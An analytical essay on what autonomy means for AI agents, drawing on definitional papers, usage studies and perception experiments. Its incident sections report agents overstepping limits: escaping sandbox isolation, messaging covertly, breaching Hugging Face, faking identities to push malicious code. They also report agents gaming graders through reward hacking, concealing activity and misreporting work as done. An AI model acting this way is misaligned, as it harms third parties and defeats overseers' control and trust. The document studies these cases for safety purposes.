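The same model would get the same marks on a reasoning test in all four cases, but its independence from the treasurer varies greatly. When she approves each step, the loop cannot do anything she has not seen first. When she approves a whole plan, she can still interrupt, but only if she is watching. When the loop runs on a timer, the work may be over before she wakes up. In every case, the goal is hers and she has the power to cancel the work.

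A language model can get more done when it runs in a loop than when it only writes instructions. When it only writes instructions, it has to plan for a bank statement it has not seen, whereas in a loop it can change the plan if an unexpected payment turns up. In both cases, it reasons equally well from the information it has.

AI companies define "agent" differently. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and contrasts it with Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own processes and use of tools. A system that waits for approval twenty times might meet Anthropic's definition, because the model chooses the steps, but it is hard to call that system independent.

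### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues make a similar comparison with a research task. They imagine an agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed computer to work on, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They describe five levels of autonomy and name each one after the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
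2. Collaborator: the user and the agent divide the work, so the agent might read reports while the user analyses data.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, but asks the user which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, for instance when a website wants a password.
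5. Observer: the agent does everything up to the finished report. The user can read its log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other way to intervene.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer does not have to give an agent more autonomy just because it has become more capable. Their five versions are sketches rather than an experiment, but the conclusion hardly needs an experiment, because a programmer can quickly add an approval screen to a highly capable model or remove one from a poor model.

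They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so the levels on their scale describe only what happens after an agent starts. If the theatre's agent ran without any approval, it could be at the same level whether a timer or the treasurer started it.

The test of autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose does not fit their conclusion very well, because it would measure how much independence an agent can handle rather than how much its designer has given it. Testers would first run an agent alone on a set of tasks and rate it at level 5 if it succeeded often enough. If it did not, a user would help a little more in each round until it did, and the rating would depend on how much help it had needed. A better model in the same software could therefore get a higher rating simply by failing less.

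Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Efficacy* combines an agent's power to change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. *Goal complexity* depends on how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can do. They give these ratings to four systems:

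| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The language models are old by the standards of 2026, but the ratings still show that a system can rate high on one property and low on another. The car is the most autonomous system in the table but can do little except drive. AlphaGo is as autonomous as Claude but can only play Go. None of the four dimensions measures intelligence, so despite its skill, AlphaGo gets only 2 for goal complexity because its single goal is to win.

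Kasirzadeh and Gabriel agree with Feng and colleagues that the same model can have a very different profile with different tools and surroundings, but add that advanced reasoning "may significantly increase autonomy", because an agent that reasons well can get past some obstacles without human guidance. The two groups disagree mostly about what "autonomy" means. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's ability to manage alone, which is close to what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency, while Feng and colleagues rate how far the designer has left the user out. The table cannot show how much reasoning contributes, since ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude differ in both the model and the tools.

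### An agent with no principal

Ferreira proposed a much stricter definition in September 2026. An agent is autonomous at a given time only if no principal (someone on whose behalf it acts) holds a mandate over it at that time. Otherwise, it is delegated. All four versions of the theatre's system are delegated under this definition, including the one that runs while the treasurer is asleep. An agent at Feng and colleagues' highest level would normally be delegated too.

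The definition applies only to systems that count as agents. For Ferreira, an agent must have standing intentions, perceive its situation, judge what matters in it, choose within constraints and revise what it does based on the results. A thermostat does not meet these conditions, but its temperature setting is a very small mandate, so Ferreira calls the thermostat a delegated system rather than a delegated agent.

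Suppose the theatre closes for good, and nobody takes over its authority to direct the agent. On the first of the next month, the timer starts the loop as usual, and the agent writes to former actors about missing receipts. If it was already an agent in Ferreira's sense, it has now become autonomous, even though its model and software have not changed and the company that hosts it can still switch it off. Ferreira's definition separates autonomy from reasoning more completely than any other in this section.

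The definition helps decide who should answer for an agent's conduct. The principal is responsible while a mandate is in force, and the agent's owner is responsible when there is none. The definition is less useful to someone worried about agents doing things nobody wanted. An agent that secretly ignores its instructions still counts as delegated, and Ferreira would count its disobedience as a violation of its constraints. The theatre's abandoned agent counts as autonomous, even though it may do nothing more harmful than annoy a few actors.

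### What twenty steps require

The treasurer is free to use the timer, but that does not make it a good idea. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability *p*, that success at one step does not affect the next, and that nobody repairs its errors. The probability of getting all *n* steps right is then $p^n$:

- 95% reliability per step: $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$
- 99% reliability per step: $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$

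A model that is right 95% of the time at each step would get the theatre's accounts wrong in nearly eight months of the year. At 99%, it would get them wrong in about two months. To get the whole job right 95% of the time, it would need to be right about 99.7% of the time at each step.

Permission to act does not depend on capability, and a timer will start a model on schedule whether the model is good or bad. But that independence is little use if the treasurer has to redo the accounts most months. Useful independence therefore depends on capability, especially for longer jobs. The weaker model would get a two-step job right about 90% of the time.

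Supervision can make up for some lack of capability. If the treasurer checks every step the 95% model takes and corrects four out of five errors, only one step in a hundred stays wrong, and the model finishes the job as often as the 99% model does alone. An agent that could find and correct the same share of its own errors would do equally well without her. A loop gives it some chance to do this, because the bank's website may return an error message that the model can use to try again. In this case, better reasoning does make an agent more independent, in that it needs less help.

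These figures are only illustrations, because real errors are rarely independent. If the model misreads the month on the bank statement, it may also get the next ten steps wrong. When errors cluster like this, more months pass without any, so the real success rate could be higher than the formula gives. Errors also differ in seriousness. A spelling mistake in the summary matters much less than paying £4,000 to the wrong supplier.

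### Agency without intelligence?

Luciano Floridi, who wrote the 2004 paper on artificial agents with J. W. Sanders, has since described AI as agency without intelligence. On this view, engineers have found ways for machines to act successfully without making them intelligent. A dishwasher cleans plates without knowing what a plate is, and a language model might likewise write a good letter without understanding it.

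Whether a language model in a loop is an agent depends on what agency requires. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, explains that Floridi rejects the standard view that agency requires mental states. For Floridi, agency is a spectrum that starts with interaction and adds autonomy and adaptability in more sophisticated forms. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that these conditions do not include having a goal. A language model in a loop easily meets at least the conditions at the lower end of the spectrum.

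Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros, who tie agency to the organisation of living things, concluded that current language models are not agents.

The claim about intelligence is harder to defend if intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach given goals. Fourie describes a pre-release cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this single case anecdotal, but the model was clearly using information about people to choose its next step toward a goal, which is reasoning whether or not the model understood anything.

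If Floridi replied that intelligence requires understanding, and that a machine can plan without understanding, then no success at planning could count against his claim of "agency without intelligence", and we would learn little from it about what machines can work out. The phrase describes a robot vacuum cleaner well, but it describes the language-model agents of 2026 poorly unless intelligence means more than solving problems. A model that only answers questions, like Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, is closer to intelligence without agency, since it can reason well while doing almost nothing.

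*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) argues that AI agents have enough autonomy to act in settings where they interact with others, not that they are more intelligent than people. People can evidently give a machine considerable independence before it reasons reliably, since language models make things up and sometimes fail at very easy problems. Campedelli says these failures make their behaviour harder to predict.

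### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They examined how greater autonomy would affect fourteen values, from accuracy to truthfulness. Some effects are mixed. For example, giving an agent more freedom can save its user more time if the agent is accurate, but can leave more mistakes to find and fix if it isn't. They found that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy.

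Their main reason is that developers lose the ability to set limits in advance. At the lower levels, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a security breach they did not foresee. Steps that each seem safe can also cause harm when combined.

Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The computers could only raise the alarm, and people had to decide how to respond. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions, but it applies less obviously to a theatre's accounts.

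Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy is also less clear than it looks. On their scale, an agent that can write and run new code is at the highest level. The research agent that Feng and colleagues imagine can run code at every level of a different scale, including the lowest, where the user does all the planning. The same agent could therefore be fully autonomous on one scale and barely autonomous on the other. The words "beyond predefined constraints" in Mitchell and colleagues' definition would resolve this conflict, but they narrow the argument to agents that can exceed the limits people set for them, which few people would defend.

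Some people defend full autonomy for general AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite Totschnig's view that a general AI would be fully autonomous, and reply that if anyone builds one, people should always keep some control over it. But Totschnig was concerned with a machine that changes its final goal, which a ban on writing code would not necessarily prevent.

The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that human involvement can make the results worse, which Feng and colleagues suggest could happen when the material is too complex for the user to follow. Suppose the theatre's agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a tired treasurer misses all its errors and spoils one correct step in fifty. The chance of a correct set of accounts falls from 82% to about 55%. Feng and colleagues add that full autonomy may also be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's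 actions cannot affect the outside world.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore go too far when they say they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but the exceptions are narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would accept full autonomy only for an agent with wholly contained effects, limited capabilities and robust alignment, meaning that it reliably does what people want. An agent that pays real suppliers does not meet the first condition.

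An approval button also doesn't guarantee that anyone is in control. A treasurer who has to approve twenty steps every month may soon start clicking without reading, a problem that Feng and colleagues leave open. She would probably do better to approve only the four payments, which are hard to reverse, and let the loop carry out the other sixteen steps by itself.

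## What deployed agents did without being told, 2025 and 2026

Programmers who use AI agents regularly often stop approving every step. The most detailed figures on this come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026. The study uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, whose sessions the company could follow from start to finish. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on Claude. The tool calls covered many more kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't see the job each one belonged to.

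Anthropic used "autonomy" loosely to mean how far an agent operates without human direction and oversight, and measured it in two ways. For Claude Code, it timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished or asked a question, or the user interrupted. For tool calls, it had Claude score each call from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently.

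### Longer turns and fewer approvals

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users was doubling, or because people had returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

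Turn length rose smoothly, whereas Anthropic argues it would have jumped at each model release if better models were the only cause. So part of the increase probably came from users, who trusted the tool more or gave it bigger jobs, and part from improvements to the software around the model. The argument isn't conclusive, because people may take weeks to switch to a new model, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would smooth out a jump a little more. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of independence. Waiting half an hour for a slow test lengthens a turn, and a faster model shortens it, without any change in how closely people supervise the agent.

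By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times. Anthropic concludes that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. In military terms, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

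Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Noticing that a request is unclear takes some reasoning, so an agent that reasons better may spend less time working alone. However, Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

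### A health check that scored 8.0

Anthropic grouped similar tool calls and averaged each group's scores for autonomy and risk. Routine health checks, in which an agent regularly checks whether a computer system is working, scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, the second-highest autonomy score among the groups Anthropic lists. Moving containers of metallic sodium and reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored lower for autonomy, at 2.9, but higher for risk, at 4.8.

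A health check is similar to what a thermostat does. Under a standing order, the agent compares some readings with what they should be and usually finds nothing wrong. The check scores high because nobody is directing the agent at the time, and the score has little to do with how much thought the task takes. Moving the chemicals safely may take more thought, but presumably somebody asked for each move.

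The main reason for caution is that Claude did the scoring. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgment, so 8.0 means only that health checks looked more independent than most other actions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In the checks they could make, Claude sometimes reported a human's involvement where there was none, so its estimate that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop is probably too high. Claude also could not tell a real financial trade from a simulated one.

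All the data came from one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can easily test an agent's work. Use has also grown since then. A later report by Anthropic, covering sessions up to April 2026, says the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

### What METR's hours measure

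METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes figures in hours that people often take for the time an agent can work alone. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it would complete half the time. METR calculates it like this:

1. Skilled people do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR records or estimates how long each one takes them.
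2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The hours therefore measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. METR says the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success at every task of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

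METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and each estimate changed somewhat. METR corrected another mistake in March. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the test may no longer be reliable for the strongest models.

Anthropic cites METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, alongside its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turns. It says the two are not directly comparable, but still thinks that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The two numbers do little to support that. If an agent took 40 minutes to fix a fault in a payroll program that a person would need five hours to fix, METR would count a five-hour task and Anthropic a 40-minute turn. METR says agents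 are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so much of the gap could come from speed.

The conditions differ as well. METR's agents work on well-specified tasks with no human help and no real consequences, and a user running a live payroll would be unlikely to leave an agent alone if it failed half the time. Anthropic has somewhat better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But better models could account for both changes.

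Even a model with a long time horizon can't act freely if a company makes it wait for approval before every step.

### Agents that waited for instructions

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a good deal of freedom and found that they seldom used it. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with an email account, a chat channel, a long-term memory and permission to edit its own operating instructions. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, chosen for their strong performance. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

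The agent loop had two timers. One prompted the agent every half hour to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needed attention, and the other started jobs at set times. An agent could have kept itself working on a long project for days by writing the next steps into its checklist. The agents did this very rarely or not at all. People started most of what the agents did, and the agents asked for detailed instructions even when their owner had told them to act autonomously. Both timers often failed, which may explain part of this, but the researchers still did not see the agents organise their own work this way after installing a better version.

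The agents obeyed strangers, revealed private information and ran destructive commands without their owners' authorisation. They also sometimes reported a job as finished when it wasn't. In a dispute over keeping something confidential, one agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

In many of these cases, someone without the authority to do so had told the agent what to do. The agents could not reliably recognise when they should defer to their owners, and they would have been safer if they had been more independent of whoever was messaging them. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their cases show what can happen but not how often.

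### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and the instructions ruled out any other approach. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

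According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and nobody had authorised any of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning.

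Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted that data. But some had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the data. They spent days trying to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding clues, but none of this improved their scores.

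Feng and colleagues describe autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. OpenAI had decided that these agents should work alone and offline, but the agents were capable enough to undo that decision. People usually set how much freedom an agent has, but these agents took more for themselves, which weaker agents could not have done.

Agents often recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Most continued anyway, though a few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". The investigators found between three and six agents that considered reporting what was going on to a human, and none that did. (Shapira and colleagues use words such as "believed" and "refused" only as shorthand for what an agent visibly did, a sensible precaution with these transcripts too.)

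One agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then wrote "GO" on the shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. No human had told it to continue, but it was still obeying an external command, which came from another agent. Like some of the agents Shapira and colleagues tested, it followed an instruction from a source with no authority over it.

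Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI could have stopped the tests but did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages, but the people who handled a security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. The main attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its agents until 20 July. The case closely matches Wiener's warning that a switch helps only someone who knows in time to use it.

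### The UK test runs

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. One of them was the agent Fourie describes, which created fake identities to get malicious code approved. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, involving seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. However, most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the rates could easily differ in another set of tests.

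AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block cyberattacks. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these broke no rule by going online, but they went beyond their task when they used that access against strangers.

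The missing prohibition helps explain what happened but doesn't excuse it. A trainee asked to find out a competitor's prices should not need a rule against posing as a tax inspector. AISI had assumed that models trained to behave well would not need such rules either. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the task's limits. In others, the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and went outside those limits anyway.

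AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. A volunteer who maintained the software had already rejected the malicious code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm. Neither AISI's agents nor OpenAI's were products in ordinary use. The table applies the five questions to all three cases.

| | Who started it? | Who could step in? | Who chose the means? | Where did the goal come from? | Who could withdraw authority? |
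|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory agents in *Agents of Chaos* | Mostly people, by message | The owner | The agent | The owner, or a stranger | The owner |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | OpenAI, once it knew | The agents, against their instructions | OpenAI, and then partly other agents | OpenAI |
| UK test runs | AISI | AISI, once it knew | The agent, with few stated limits | AISI | AISI |

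People started nearly all of this activity and supplied most of the goals. The main exception is the goals that OpenAI's agents adopted from one another. In the two July incidents, people had not agreed to the methods the agents used or to how far the agents went.

### Rogue machines or overzealous ones?

Scientific American's headline, *AI agents went rogue again*, sums up a common reading of the UK tests. Strictly, an agent has gone rogue only if it pursues an aim of its own against the wishes of the people it works for. On the rival reading, the agents pursued their assigned goals too literally, and the break-ins and fake identities were instrumental goals, like the coffee robot's attack on its owner. AISI favours something like the second reading, since it says the agent took these actions to complete its assigned task.

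In the Hugging Face breach, the agents pursued a passing grade instead of following OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, meaning that a system finds an unintended way to earn the reward it was trained to seek. An agent that took the instructions literally would have used only the specified weakness and stopped if that was impossible, so it is not quite right to say that these agents took them "too literally". OpenAI had never written down "get a pass by any means" as the goal, but the agents' training contributed to it.

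OpenAI says looking up solutions online was a main cause of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly looking for information about the grader. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly looking for information about the grader and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. Agents with either motive were trying to get a passing grade, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem.

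Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might be useful to the others. This is harder to explain under the second reading, since an agent interested only in its own grade would not volunteer unless it thought it had already failed, as some of the volunteers did. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. If the willingness to help did too, then these agents had a goal that nobody had assigned to them for this job. That is some support for calling them rogue, although wanting to help other agents is very different from wanting to target Hugging Face for their own purposes.

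Further tests could help decide between the two readings. If agents misbehave only to pass, they should stop when they have an honest way to pass, or when they can earn credit for reporting that a task is impossible. Messages were concentrated on unsolved tasks, which suggests that these options would help, but the UK runs in which agents ignored an available solution suggest that they would not always be enough. If agents have an aim of their own, it should show up in unrelated work. For example, an agent booking trains would also try to collect passwords it didn't need.

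OpenAI found that its model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. A model with a settled aim of its own would probably not be so easy to divert, unless it was waiting for a better opportunity.

Whether the agents hid from people also matters, because a machine with plans of its own would have good reason to. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to get around automated checks, but only rare and weak signs of hiding from humans. However, they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but say they might have missed it. AISI isn't certain when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If an agent took the maintainer for a character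 in an exercise, its behavior would be much weaker evidence about its willingness to deceive.

The most useful evidence would probably be a record of what the models' training rewarded. OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond the permitted limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators establish which motives lay behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Wijk and colleagues could not do this for the breach because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

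## Why observers infer one from the other: experiments from 1944 to 2026

Someone who calls an AI agent "rogue" infers from what it did without permission that it has an aim of its own. People draw similar conclusions from much less evidence. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed three groups of undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

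Heider and Simmel asked the 34 viewers in their first group only to write down what happened in the film. All but one described living things, mostly people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fought over a woman. The one viewer who described the film in geometric terms still called the large triangle "he" in her last sentence.

A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people and say what kind of person each one was. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, but only 13 thought the small triangle clever or crafty, five thought the disc clever, and three thought the large triangle stupid. According to Heider and Simmel, the large triangle looks stupid because the other two lock it in the house, and the small one looks clever because it seems to be behind the trick. All three shapes moved without visible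 help, so viewers apparently judged cleverness by who outwitted whom.

The third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, though their stories varied much more.

The film had no shape that moved only on command, so Heider and Simmel could not compare the two cases. In fact, none of the shapes had any independence, because they were cardboard cut-outs that someone moved a short distance between exposures.

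### Self-control and thought in one factor

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a frog, a baby, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Most surveys asked about one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain, and had the respondent compare every pair of characters on it. The analysis then went like this:

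1. Average the ratings to give each character a score for each capacity.
2. Work out how closely each capacity's scores match every other capacity's across the 13 characters.
3. Use factor analysis, a statistical method, to group the capacities that rank the characters in similar ways.

The capacities fell into two groups. "Experience" contained eleven, such as hunger, fear and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. "Agency" accounted for 8% and contained self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Agency therefore combined governing oneself with thinking, as Kant's idea of autonomy does. Participants also thought that characters with higher Agency scores deserved more punishment if they had caused a death (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for Experience).

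This is weaker evidence for the confusion than it looks. People presumably think a grown woman both plans better and has more self-control than a frog. If they rank the other characters in much the same order on both, the two capacities will end up in one factor, even if nobody thinks one is a sign of the other. Self-control is also different from independence. A butler can keep his temper all day while carrying out orders.

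Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) made the first of these objections in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*. They got the same two factors when they repeated the original method, but then they reversed the method and had each person rate a character on 40 capacities. In their first study, 405 people judged either a beetle or a robot, and the capacities fell into three groups, which Weisman and colleagues called body, heart and mind.

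"Having free will" grouped with hunger and pain on the body factor. An item's loading, a number from −1 to 1, measures how closely it follows a factor. Free will had a loading of 0.71 on the body factor and 0.09 on the mind factor. "Doing computations" had a loading of −0.73 on the body factor, so people who said their character had free will tended to say that it could not compute. But "making choices" grouped with the mind factor.

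Weisman and colleagues suspect that people took "free will" to mean starting to act without outside causes or constraints, which is close to independence from command. If they are right, people easily separated this kind of independence from calculation when thinking about beetles and robots. The separation was less sharp in their fourth study, in which 431 people each judged one of 21 characters, from an adult human to a stapler. Free will still loaded mainly on the body factor, but its loading on the mind factor rose to 0.38. This may be because the list now included several humans and clever animals, in which will and thought do occur together.

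### The same tasks, with and without independence

A more direct test is to vary a machine's independence while keeping its abilities the same. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tried this with descriptions of an imaginary assistant called Corion. All 254 American adults in their first experiment read that Corion did calculations, solved problems, and searched for and summarised information. Half also read that Corion could never turn itself on, and the other half read that it could at any time. In the second version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and read about wind and heat instead.

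The independent Corion scored about 28 points higher on a 100-point scale of how much mind it had, and about 30 points higher for sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, although its description included nothing about feelings. These are very large effects. But the mind scale averages items such as "having feelings" with items such as "thinking analytically", so the total doesn't show how much cleverer the independent Corion seemed. Corion's abilities also differed slightly between versions. The independent one got curious about the wind, which suggests thought regardless of who turned the machine on.

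The second experiment reversed the test by telling another 256 people that Corion either had or lacked senses, feelings and moods. People rated the Corion with feelings about 37 points higher on autonomy, though its description did not mention independence. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether people take thought as a sign of will, but it isn't very close, because having feelings is different from reasoning.

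In two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, every participant read about both properties, for instance that Corion was independent but felt nothing. The inferences were much weaker. After allowing for the effect of the autonomy description itself, sentience accounted for only 4 or 5% of the variation in how autonomous Corion seemed. Autonomy accounted for about 2% of the variation in how sentient it seemed. So people seem to infer one property from the other mainly when they have information about only one. General ratings of mind still rose clearly with autonomy, but far more with sentience.

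In both of the larger experiments, reading about an autonomous Corion also slightly increased the harm people expected from AI in general, while reading about a sentient one did not. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck had similarly found in *Can we control it?* (2017) that people saw autonomous robots as a threat to their safety, resources and identity as humans.

In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2020) tested a small rolling robot modelled on a Star Wars character. It ran two programs, both without anyone steering it. One program reacted to its sensors in a fixed way. The other kept adjusting itself to make its sensor readings as varied as possible while still being able to predict them, which is a simple mathematical version of curiosity. The robot rolled around a walled table while 24 people, mostly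 university staff and students, nudged it with a wand for about five minutes per program. They were asked only to find out whether the robot behaved differently under the two programs, so that they would not judge it by how well it did a job.

People rated the self-adjusting robot about 0.8 of a point warmer on a seven-point scale and about 0.8 of a point more alive on a five-point scale. Their ratings of intelligence differed by an estimated 0.1 of a point, well within what chance would produce, although with so few people the study could have missed a real difference of half a point. Only the self-adjusting program could make the robot reverse or wobble, which may be why it looked more alive.

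In an earlier trial, the table had an open edge, and participants saw whichever robot was more likely to roll off as less competent. Like Heider and Simmel's viewers, they seem to have judged ability by success. Movement that nobody appears to direct makes a thing look alive, but the evidence that it also makes a thing look clever is much weaker.

### Who caused the harm

Independence most clearly affects judgments of responsibility. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, published in March 2026, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado had about 160 people each read one of three versions of a story about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after dealing with a user. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking. In the third, the AI also set the goal, having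 worked out that money would give it more influence. Participants rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

| What the user specified | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Could foresee it: AI | Could foresee it: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 | 52 | 81 |
| Goal only | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 | 69 | 42 |
| Neither | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 | 69 | 41 |

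The AI did the hacking in every version, but people saw it as the main cause only when it had chosen the method. Whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. In Castelfranchi's terms, people reacted strongly to executive autonomy and hardly at all to motivational autonomy, the kind that most worries people who fear a machine with its own agenda.

Observers rated the AI as better able to foresee the losses when nobody had told it to hack. They seem to have inferred thought from independence, but an AI that comes up with hacking by itself has also done more reasoning than one that follows an instruction to hack. Because the experiment varied independence and visible reasoning together, it cannot separate their effects. The difference in foresight also did not reappear when Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story.

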